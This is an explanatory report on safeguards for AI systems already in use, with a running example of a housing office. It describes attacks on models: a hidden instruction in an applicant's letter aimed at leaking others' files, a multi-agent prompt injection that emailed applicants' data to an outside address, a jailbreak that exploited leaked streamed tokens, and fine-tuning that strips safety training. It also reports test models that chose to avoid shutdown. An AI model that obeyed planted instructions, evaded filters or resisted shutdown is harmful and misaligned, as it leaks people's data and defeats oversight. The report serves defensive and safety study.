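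Freezing a model is harder when it belongs to another company. *Test Before You Deploy* points out that providers of language models change the model, its safety policies and the surrounding software without changing the address that customers' software calls. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) checked the public documentation of nine providers. One of them, DeepSeek, used a single model name for ten documented releases in nineteen months. Five of the nine documented a way to request a fixed version, and two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests.

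The deployer's own changes can be just as hard to notice. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists edited prompts and updated reference documents among the changes that can alter a product's behaviour while its code stays the same.

An update can also do harm even when it improves average performance. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of five small open models. Average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming problems, where the old versions had each solved between 43 and 125, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. In another test, an old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its replacement chose the howler monkey.

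The two researchers also looked for a warning sign of which answers an update would spoil, but no sign worked for every task and every update. They tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model, and only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain. Larger models may break fewer answers, but a deployer still can't assume that a model that is better overall will be better for every applicant.

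### Twenty good parts

Small error rates add up even more in a pipeline longer than the housing office's three stages. If 20 independent steps each handle 99 percent of cases correctly, 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, of cases will have no errors. Nearly one applicant in five would have an error in their case, even though every step would pass an inspection that required 99 percent accuracy.

Real errors are seldom independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The share of cases that get through without an error could range from 80 percent, if no two steps ever failed on the same file, to 99 percent, if all 20 steps failed on the same difficult files.

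The formula also assumes that a step remains 99 percent accurate whatever the previous step gives it. The housing office's scoring model may do much worse on the script's forms than on the clerks'. But a later step can correct an earlier mistake, as when a caseworker notices that a form contradicts the doctor's note.

Only a test of the whole pipeline can show which errors coincide and how one part's mistakes affect another. Sculley and colleagues warned that such tests are often expensive for pipelines that grew piece by piece, which is one reason organisations put them off.

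### Six kinds of safeguard

Many of the things a deployer can add without changing the model itself fall into six groups:

| Safeguard | What it receives | What it does | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Requests and answers | Block or escalate suspicious ones | Computing, and harmless requests blocked | They miss unfamiliar or disguised content |
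| Narrower permissions | Each action the AI attempts | Refuse anything not on an approved list | Some legitimate tasks become impossible | A permitted action does the damage |
| Isolated execution | Code or files from the AI or from strangers | Runs them in a sealed-off environment | Setup work, and slower links to other systems | Someone opens a connection for convenience |
| Human approval | A proposed decision and its evidence | Accepts, changes or rejects it | Staff time and delay | The reviewer approves without reading |
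| Logging with a stop function | A record of every step | Lets staff trace a fault and halt the system | Storage, privacy risks, and lost service during a halt | Nobody reads the log or dares to stop the system |
| A simple fallback controller | A signal that the AI has crossed a limit | Takes over with fixed, tested rules | Less capability | It takes over too late, or can't handle the case |

Any of these can create a new problem. Suppose the housing office buys a general-purpose filter that blocks violent content before it reaches the summariser. An applicant fleeing an abusive partner describes the abuse in her statement, and the filter blocks it, as its supplier intended. The summary omits her statement, so the script records no urgent need and she gets a low score, even though she is one of the people the office most needs to help.

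### What classifiers cost and catch

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of one added safeguard, a pair of classifiers (programs that sort items into categories, here harmful and harmless). In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed one classifier on the requests going into a Claude model and another on the answers coming out. The second could cut off an answer partway through. The researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, so they could cover a new danger by changing the list and retraining.

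Researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version of their safeguards and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a dangerous field. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, apart from one apparent success that exploited a fault elsewhere. This version also refused far too many harmless requests.

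A milder version was more practical. In automated tests it refused over 95 percent of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. The evidence from human attackers concerns the strict version, so it doesn't show how well the milder one would resist them.

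The apparent success came from a flaw in the software around the classifier. After the classifier flagged an answer, the system kept sending text for up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the flaw, because the classifier itself worked correctly.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported a stronger design that used less compute. Attackers had found ways past classifiers that judged requests and answers separately, so the new classifier reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. This was safer but took 50 percent more compute than the previous system. To reduce that, the team added a first check that uses very little compute, screens every exchange, and passes only the suspicious ones to the full classifier.

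That lightweight check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier that needs more computing. The complete system needed 3.5 percent of the extra computing that the previous generation did. In a month-long trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of requests for refusal. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, participants found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

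These results are impressive, but few deployers could repeat them. Anthropic controls the model, so it can read the internal numbers that a probe uses, whereas the housing office only pays for summaries. The forbidden subjects are also unusually narrow, so most ordinary requests don't come close to them. A filter for something as vague as "unfair refusals" would probably make many more mistakes. Determined attackers have also defeated many added defences, so a good test result only covers the attacks tried so far.

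### A million requests

Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest would block 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

The filter stops 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests. It also blocks 1 percent of the 999,000 harmless requests, which is 9,990, or more than ten for every harmful request it stops. A manager who hears only that the filter is "95 percent effective" would not expect that many harmless requests to be blocked.

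False alarms outnumber correct ones because harmful requests are rare. At the 0.05 percent refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, a million requests would produce 500 refusals, some of them presumably justified. For a widely used service, lowering the false-alarm rate can matter as much to users as catching the last few harmful requests.

A second filter could catch most of the remaining 50 harmful requests, depending on how much its misses overlap with the first filter's. If it also catches 95 percent and its misses are independent of the first's, only 2 or 3 requests get past both. If it misses the same requests as the first, all 50 still get through.

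Most real pairs lie somewhere in between. If each filter misses a share *m* of harmful requests, and *r* is the correlation between their misses (0 for independent, 1 for identical), the share that gets past both is *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*). With *m* at 5 percent, the results are:

| Correlation between misses | Harmful requests that pass both filters, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.21 | 12 |
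| 0.39 | 21 |
| 1 | 50 |

The two middle correlations come from studies of AI models that judge written material, a task close to filtering. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 language questions to nine models from seven families. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula for correlated votes, the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, which would hardly ever happen with independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The most accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

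Taking a vote among models doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. When models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

A second filter is more useful if it works differently from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier protected better than combining the two classifiers. A deployer without access to the model's internals could combine a language model with a keyword search or a human reviewer.

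The deployer also has to decide what happens when two filters disagree. If either one can block a request, and their false alarms are independent, the number of harmless requests blocked rises from 9,990 to about 19,900. If both must flag a request to block it, that number falls to about 100, but the number of harmful requests that get through rises from 50 to about 98. Anthropic's arrangement avoids much of this trade-off. Its first check can raise many false alarms because the second rechecks flagged requests before the system refuses anything.

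### Limiting what the AI can do

Filters are meant to recognise bad content, while permissions limit the damage when a filter misses something. Permissions matter most for agents, because an agent that reads a document may follow instructions a stranger has hidden in it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. For example, a housing applicant could hide a sentence in her letter telling the housing office's agent to send her the files of everyone ahead of her in the queue.

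CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading untrusted material. One language model receives only the user's instruction and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model reads the documents but can't use tools. Ordinary software then runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that this software also checks security rules before each action, so it can stop private data from going to the wrong address even if an attacker has altered the recipient.

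The hidden sentence therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can still distort what the second model writes, because that model has to read it. If an applicant hides the words "this case is extremely urgent", CaMeL will stop those words from triggering an unplanned letter, but the summary may still call the case urgent. Other safeguards are needed to keep the summary accurate.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several agents stay safe together when CaMeL protects each one. One agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The first agent and the coordinator both correctly treated it as untrusted data. But the coordinator then pasted the text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction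 and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Every agent had followed its own rules, so certifying each one separately would have missed the fault. The researchers fixed it by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the software block untrusted data from the instruction channel.

Without CaMeL, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9 percent of tests on average across five models. With CaMeL on each agent, the rate fell to 0.2 percent, and with the separate channels no attack succeeded. But in a different set of 112 professional tasks, protecting each agent lowered the share the system completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2.

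Older pipelines may gain the most from added protection. GPT-4.1, an older model, followed planted instructions in 36.1 percent of tests without CaMeL and 0.5 percent with it, whereas the newer GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. The two strongest models also lost fewer points when CaMeL was added, 13.4 on average, so a deployer with an old model may see the largest loss as well as the largest benefit, and replacing the model could be cheaper than protecting it.

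Isolated execution restricts what the AI can reach from the computer on which it works. For example, an agent can open applicants' attachments in an environment with no access to the case database or the internet. A malicious file can then damage only that environment, which the office can delete. Isolation doesn't prevent the agent from writing a wrong summary, and it protects other systems only as long as staff don't connect them to the environment.

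### People, records and a way back

Human approval is the easiest safeguard to add, but it is also the one most likely to weaken with use. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) divide it into three types. The system waits for a person's approval before taking actions that can't be undone. It takes reversible actions with moderate risk immediately and queues them for review. For the rest, people check a sample. Paul and Nandy also recommend comparing the length of the queue with the number of reviewers, since an agent can finish a task in under two seconds, which is too fast for any reviewer to keep up.

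The housing office could require a caseworker's approval before the system sends a refusal, review requests for missing documents after they go out, and check a sample of routine acknowledgements. If every letter needed approval, caseworkers would soon be approving hundreds of harmless letters a week without reading them, and might approve bad refusals the same way.

Logging can help staff find the cause of a mistake and prevent it from recurring, though it doesn't prevent the first one. How fast staff can stop the system also matters. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of old experimental code still in its system. At about $10 million a minute, a stop procedure that required a ten-minute phone call would have cost about $100 million.

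Stopping an AI system leaves its work undone, so if people depend on it, something else has to take over. In machines, engineers often use a simple controller whose behaviour they can check completely. It does less than the AI but keeps the machine within safe limits. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) notes that switching to a traditional system at a safety threshold suits many kinds of AI but limits what the AI can do. The method also requires a safe state to return to. A vehicle can usually slow down and stop, but an office can't leave homeless applicants waiting indefinitely.

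### A plan for the housing office

The office should first find out who uses its scores. After warning staff so that no urgent case gets stuck, it can restrict access to the spreadsheet and see who complains. The emergency accommodation team would then appear on the inventory, and the analysts would know to consult that team before changing anything.

In the same week, a technician should build the hold on refusals into the mail system, so that the agent can draft a refusal but can't send it without a caseworker's recorded approval. The technician then has to test the hold by trying to send refusals without approval, with an expired approval, and with an approval for a different applicant. Anthropic's 128-token flaw is a good reason to test the connection as well as the rule.

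The hold is manageable for an office this size. If the office handles 1,000 applications a year and drafts 300 refusals, and a caseworker spends 20 minutes reviewing each refusal, the reviews take 100 hours a year. Caseworkers should read the original papers and write down their own view before they see the score, because seeing it first makes it easy to agree with it. A manager could occasionally add a refusal known to be wrong without telling the caseworkers. If they miss four out of ten of these, the safeguard is much weaker than it looks.

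Next, the office needs a check on the summaries that doesn't share their weaknesses. A second language model might well overlook the same doctor's note on page nine. A simple program could instead search the original papers for words such as "wheelchair", "stairs" and "dialysis", and alert a clerk when it finds one but the form shows no medical need. It would raise some false alarms, for example when a letter mentions noisy stairs, but a clerk could dismiss each in a few seconds. Neither the program nor the summariser can read a badly scanned page, so unreadable pages should go straight to a person.

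The office already has a suitable fallback, because the analysts did test the scoring model on forms completed by hand. If the summaries start failing, the office can switch off the script and return to the old method, with caseworkers approving any refusals. This is slower and works only if some clerks still know how to do it, so they should process a few applications by hand every month. A named manager on each shift should have the authority to make the switch without asking anyone.

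The office needs a separate procedure for model updates. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a gate that blocks a new model version until it passes predefined tests. The office can do this only if its suppliers let it keep using the old version during testing, so it should ask for that in its contracts. If they refuse, it can rerun its 200 old applications every month to look for unannounced changes.

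*RADE* (2026) offers a measure for these reruns, the share of cases whose outcome differs between two versions. Suppose a new summariser changes 12 outcomes out of 200, or 6 percent. Caseworkers read the 12 files and find that the new version corrected eight old mistakes and made four new ones. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, but the office should find out what the four applicants affected by the new mistakes have in common before it accepts the update. If all four sent handwritten letters, the office can stop using the summariser for such letters.

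The measure can't detect a refusal that stays a refusal but now gives the wrong appeal deadline, so someone also has to read a few letters. The sample of 200 cases is also small. An update that spoils one case in 100 has a 13 percent chance (0.99^200) of spoiling none of them.

Even with these safeguards, the office has to look for the next weakest part of the pipeline. Caseworkers now check every refusal, but the score also decides who waits longest. An applicant whose medical need is missing from the summary may score just above the refusal threshold. Because she isn't refused, no caseworker reads her file, and she spends years near the bottom of the list. The keyword search should catch some of these cases. To look for the others, the office could have a caseworker read 50 files a year from the bottom of the list and compare the errors there with those among the refusals.

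## Changing, replacing or withdrawing the model

Every safeguard in the housing office's plan leaves its models unchanged. If a technician switches off the keyword search and the hold on refusals, the pipeline will make the same mistakes as before. A provider can instead change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. Every copy of the altered model then includes the change, even when customers add no filter. But engineers can seldom tell which weights hold a particular fact or behavior, so a change may only partly work or may damage something else in the model.

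The office itself can change only the scoring model its analysts built in 2019. For the summaries and the agent, it has to switch to another model, stop using one, or rely on its suppliers to make changes.

### Safety fine-tuning

Developers first pretrain a language model by having it predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. In safety fine-tuning, the examples show desired behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime.

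*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used a typical two-stage training process. The first stage adjusted the model's weights so that its answers became more like those in 2.15 million example conversations, 150,000 of them about safety. The second stage adjusted the weights to make the better answer in each of 270,000 pairs more likely than the worse one.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested such training in *Safety Pretraining* by sending their models harmful requests from four public test sets and counting how often the models complied. They also sent 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects to see whether the models refused too much. They then fine-tuned the models on maths problems and repeated the harmful requests. Before the maths training, all the models complied with few of the harmful requests. Afterwards, a model with ordinary pretraining complied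 with 38.8 percent, although the maths problems contained nothing harmful.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) helps to explain why the protection is so fragile. It cites evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and that as few as ten hostile examples can undo it. A deployer that fine-tunes a purchased model on its own letters, just to match its house style, could weaken the model's safety without noticing, so it should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

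### Unlearning

Unlearning means removing a particular capability, or the influence of particular data, from a trained model. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) restricts the term to methods that change the model's weights, which excludes output filters.

Suppose a developer trained a model on data *D* and now wants to remove the part *D_f*, the "forget set". The rest, *D_r*, is the "retain set". The ideal result is the model the developer would have got by training on *D_r* alone. Training involves chance, so the formal definition compares probabilities. For any set of possible models *B*, it requires that

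P(unlearning gives a model in *B*) ≤ e^ε × P(retraining gives a model in *B*) + δ,

and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 percent likelier under one method than under the other.

Retraining from scratch on the retain set, *D_r*, is exact but very expensive for a large model, so developers usually approximate it. They adjust the weights to make the model worse at predicting the forget set, while training on the retain set to preserve its other abilities. Another method, RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of the unwanted subject towards a random one.

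Nobody can check the formal definition of unlearning directly on a large model, so researchers test for its expected effects. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tests whether the model retains the target knowledge, whether it remains useful, whether it leaks private data and whether an attacker can recover the supposedly forgotten information. The recovery test is the hardest to pass. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that attackers can quickly restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on a small dataset, and that unlearning, like safety fine-tuning, mostly hides knowledge without removing it.

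In a pipeline, the information may also exist outside the model. If a supplier removed one applicant's medical history from its model, the housing office's saved summaries would still contain it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that tests of the model alone can't show that information has been removed from a system with external memory or later updates.

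### Keeping knowledge out from the start

If hidden knowledge comes back so easily, a developer might do better to leave it out of training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, training one model of 6.9 billion weights on unfiltered text and others of the same size on text with material related to biological weapons removed. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A less strict version had a classifier review some of the flagged documents. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on tests of the removed subject and about as well on unrelated tests.

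The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier protections added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly disabled the added protection used for comparison, but did not have this effect on the filtered models.

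Filtering fails if someone supplies the missing knowledge. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it. The added protection helped against this, but no combination of protections withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. A pipeline that lets its model search the web may therefore lose much of the benefit of filtering.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further and trained models against the unwanted subject during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in. After filtering out medical documents, they interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. These are the results for their largest models, with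 about a billion weights:

| Protection | Medical text needed to undo it (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering out whole documents | 0.10 |
| The same, with RMU unlearning added afterwards | 0.15 |
| Filtering out individual medical words | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents and training against medicine | 2.09 |

Unlearning after pretraining added very little, while suppression during pretraining made the attack take about 20 times longer. But the attack still succeeded every time, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

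These amounts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two tests measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about a narrow technical subject, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, an ability that probably returns sooner. Either way, filtering makes an attack more expensive but not impossible. Collecting the training text may cost more than the training itself, since the dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues relied on reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

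### Building in good behaviour

Filtering works less well when the aim is to change what a model is willing to do. Maini and colleagues pretrained models of 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures of text, gave them all the same kind of safety fine-tuning, and then fine-tuned them on maths:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after the maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
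| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning tags on harmful text, used to steer answers | 8.4% |

The model that had read only the safest text did worst, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is compatible with their own success because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove. A general tendency, such as a willingness to comply, can arise from almost any text, and a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results. A regulator who demanded "safe training data" without specifying which problem it should solve could make some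 models worse.

Adding the warning tags only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30 percent after the maths training. But safety measures don't have to start at the beginning of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started them after 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. With ordinary methods of generating answers, starting after about 20 percent gave the best protection after maths training. Models that started earlier also saw more safety text in total, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of timing.

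### Can an existing model catch up?

Owners of existing models can't restart training from the beginning, so experiments with late additions to training matter more to them. Tice and colleagues trained models on millions of invented documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behave well under pressure. They then asked the models to choose between two actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. Before any fine-tuning, the documents cut the share of bad choices from 45 to 9 percent. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to behave well, a model trained on the documents chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for one trained without them.

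In a separate comparison of timing, a model trained on such documents throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2 percent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 15.2 percent for one trained on them only in the last 1 percent of its training. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by continuing to train a model it already has.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They added short reflections on right and wrong to about a tenth of the pretraining documents, either throughout pretraining or only near the end. Adding them near the end was enough to make models resist jailbreaks, but only starting early improved their choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training material. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a small model to 19 in a larger one with more training.

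The two teams may disagree because their tests differed. Tice and colleagues wrote their documents around situations that appeared in many of the test questions, so the model had to generalize less from late training. If so, late training can fix problems the developer has foreseen but may not help with new ones. Both tests also asked the model to choose between two written answers, which is very different from observing what an agent does.

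In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a way to transfer built-in safety to an existing model. The existing model, the "student", writes an answer to a prompt about a harmful subject. At each step, a safety-pretrained "teacher" gives probabilities for the next token, and the training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the student writes the answers, the training corrects the student's own mistakes.

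After later fine-tuning on maths, the student's compliance with harmful requests rose by 5.00 percentage points, compared with 11.58 for a model that had received only safety fine-tuning. The student also kept more of its general ability, averaging 48.2 percent on three standard tests against the teacher's 27.4. This is the closest these experiments come to a true retrofit, but the student still lost some of its protection, and the method requires access to the student's weights. The models in all these studies are far smaller than the best current ones.

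### What unlearning could do under the AI Act

Marino and colleagues list six ways in which unlearning could help providers comply with the EU AI Act, each with a serious obstacle:

| Aim | What the provider would remove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mislabelled or outdated records | Finding enough of them |
| Less bias | Records or patterns behind unequal results | It can't supply missing data |
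| Confidentiality | Private records that an attacker could extract | Removal can expose similar records |
| Resistance to data poisoning | Records planted by an attacker | Current methods mostly fail |
| Fewer harmful outputs | Dangerous knowledge | The model may piece it together from other data |
| Copyright compliance | Protected works | Similar output can still arise from other data |

They argue that unlearning will reach its potential as a compliance tool only if researchers and lawmakers work together to overcome these obstacles. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and cybersecurity from high-risk systems, so an imperfect method could be enough to meet those requirements. A provider that removed half its mislabelled records might reach the required accuracy without any mathematical guarantee, though some studies suggest that partial removal can backfire.

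But unlearning can't repair the training data. Article 10 of the Act sets requirements for the data behind high-risk systems. Marino and colleagues read it as applying to the dataset, so a provider with a defective dataset would be in breach whatever it later did to the model. They apply the same logic to copyright. If a developer trained on a publisher's books after the publisher had opted out, the violation happened during training.

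This seems the better reading of Article 10, since otherwise a provider could collect data carelessly and promise to clean up the model later. The authors would like lawmakers or courts to confirm it. They also point out that the Act does not say whether a provider that repairs its data must then remove the old data's effect on the model. If it must, unlearning could be much cheaper than retraining from scratch.

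Suppose the housing office trained its 2019 scoring model on 9,000 old applications, only 12 of them from wheelchair users. The model may score wheelchair users inaccurately because it had too few examples. Deleting records won't fix this, so the analysts have to collect more of these applications and retrain the model. If a clerk had instead entered a month of applications wrongly, the analysts could delete that month's records and retrain. This would be exact unlearning, and it might take minutes for such a small model.

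### Replacing a model

When a model is hard to repair, a deployer can switch to a safer one, and sometimes it has to switch because the supplier withdraws the old one. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI shut off 17 model versions, and software connected to them had to switch models (Batista, 2026, *Fim de uma era*). Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) warned that these included versions customers had fine-tuned. A customer can keep its training examples, but the weights it paid to adjust are part of the old model, so it has to fine-tune a new one and test it again.

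OpenAI will shut off another group of models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 14 January 2027, and some deployers may not know that this affects them. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), these models may be running inside plugins for website software. A website owner who installed such a plugin years ago might learn about the model only when the plugin stops working.

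A better model can still break a pipeline built around the old one. Suppose the housing office's old summariser always ended with a line headed "Medical needs", and the clerk's script copies whatever follows those words into the form. The new summariser describes the doctor's note more accurately in its first paragraph but leaves out the heading. The script finds nothing to copy and leaves the field blank, so the office wrongly refuses the application.

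With a new scoring model, the office would have to reset the refusal threshold, and nobody remembers how the technician chose the current one. If the old model's scores averaged 55 and the new one's average 48, the office will probably refuse more people at a threshold of 40, even if the new model ranks them more fairly.

### Running both versions

Software teams replacing a model can run the old and new versions at the same time. In a shadow run, both versions process every real case, but only the old version's results are used. Staff compare the two sets of results and investigate any differences. In a gradual switch, the new version handles a small share of cases and its results are used. The team raises that share if nothing goes wrong.

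A gradual switch suits a service with millions of users, but the housing office gets only about 20 applications a week. A 5 percent share would be one application a week, so a fault affecting one in 50 would turn up about once a year. A ten-week shadow run would cover about 200 applications and catch the same fault about four times. The office would pay for two summarisers during those weeks and would need permission to send applicants' papers to both suppliers. The agent needs extra care, because if its shadow copy could send real letters, every applicant would get duplicates.

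The office can roll back only if it has saved the old model version, prompts, script and threshold together. Restoring only the model would leave it running on prompts written for its replacement. The office should also decide in advance what would trigger a rollback, such as two missed medical needs in a week, because people who have spent months on a new system tend to find reasons to keep it.

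Rolling back doesn't recall letters already sent, so caseworkers need to recheck every case the new version handled, and the office needs a list of those cases. Rolling back also works only while the supplier still offers the old version, so an office that starts its trial in the week the old version is shut down won't be able to return to it.

### Taking a model out of service

Withdrawing a model is like demolishing a building, as happened to many brick buildings in Los Angeles and Long Beach. It makes sense when a model's faults are too dangerous to leave and too expensive to fix. Withdrawal is much quicker than demolition if the provider runs the model on its own servers, and a provider that keeps the weights can switch the model back on.

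People who relied on a withdrawn model still lose something, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. The company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, almost a year before the date it set for withdrawing it from business software. 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report from that October, describes users still campaigning for GPT-4o's return. Some complained that newer models had become stupider, and one praised GPT-4o for following jokes and tone of voice in a live video conversation.

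As with GPT-4o, users reacted badly when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November, calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Posts by devoted users don't show how many people feel this way, and a popular model isn't necessarily a safe one. But a regulator that orders a withdrawal should expect resistance from users as well as the provider, and should give people time to move their work unless the danger is urgent.

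One GPT-4o supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of its retired models, without the training data or methods. He objected that the company considers GPT-4o obsolete enough to retire, yet too valuable to ever release. Publishing the weights would let users keep the model they like and researchers continue studying it, without OpenAI paying to run it.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Anyone can copy them and run them on a private computer, where the original developer cannot update them or switch them off. O'Brien and colleagues quote the *International AI Safety Report* as saying that nobody can roll back all the existing copies once weights are public. Users can also fine-tune away the safety training or run the model without the provider's filters.

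A regulator could still order websites to stop offering a dangerous model and ban organisations such as the housing office from using it. That would probably end most ordinary use, but it wouldn't stop someone who already has a copy and wants to do harm. A provider therefore has to do its most careful testing before it releases the weights, including tests of what the model can do after hostile fine-tuning.

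## Showing that a system already in use is safe

A provider can test a model before releasing its weights, but the imaginary housing office has to gather evidence about a pipeline that is already sending letters, without the records that careful designers would have kept. Britain's Ministry of Defence faced this problem with the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that had been flying for about thirty years when work on its safety case began. The safety case missed the main danger, and 14 people died.

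### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) also ties the argument to "a given environment", so a case for an office that handles 20 applications a week wouldn't cover one that handles 2,000.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "no refusal goes out without a caseworker's approval". Evidence, such as the office's mail log, establishes facts. The argument connects the two, in this case by reasoning that every letter passes through the mail system, so the log would show any unapproved refusal. If the agent can also send letters from a second account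 outside that system, the claim could be false even if the log is accurate.

A broad safety claim needs to be broken down into smaller ones. *MASSC Issue 3*, a British manual on safety cases for military aircraft, starts from the claim that an aircraft is acceptably safe for a particular operation and environment. It divides this into a claim that the aircraft is safe to operate and a claim that people operate it safely. The second depends partly on the crew's competence, which depends on their qualifications, recent practice and regular assessments. Logbooks and instructors' certificates provide the evidence. The manual advises against claiming that all aircrew are qualified, because training units fly with trainees. A better claim is that everyone is either qualified or learning from a qualified instructor, which records can confirm.

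Engineers who write a safety case during design can change the design when they can't support a claim. Once the design is finished, changes are expensive, and engineers are tempted to write what the safety engineer Tim Kelly calls an "apologetic" safety case, which explains away each fault. They also lack information they would need, such as the reason for the refusal threshold and the suppliers' training data, which are both missing from the housing office's inventory entry. Nobody measured how many facts the summaries omitted in 2023, and nobody can do so now if the supplier has since withdrawn the model used then.

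### The Nimrod

Nimrod XV230 entered service with the Royal Air Force in October 1969. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into its loss, and his report was *The Nimrod Review* (2009). *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a training company's reprint of his summary, traces the accident to three design decisions. The original manufacturer fitted a duct for very hot air in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning unit to the duct in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. As a result, escaping fuel could reach a hot pipe inside the fuselage.

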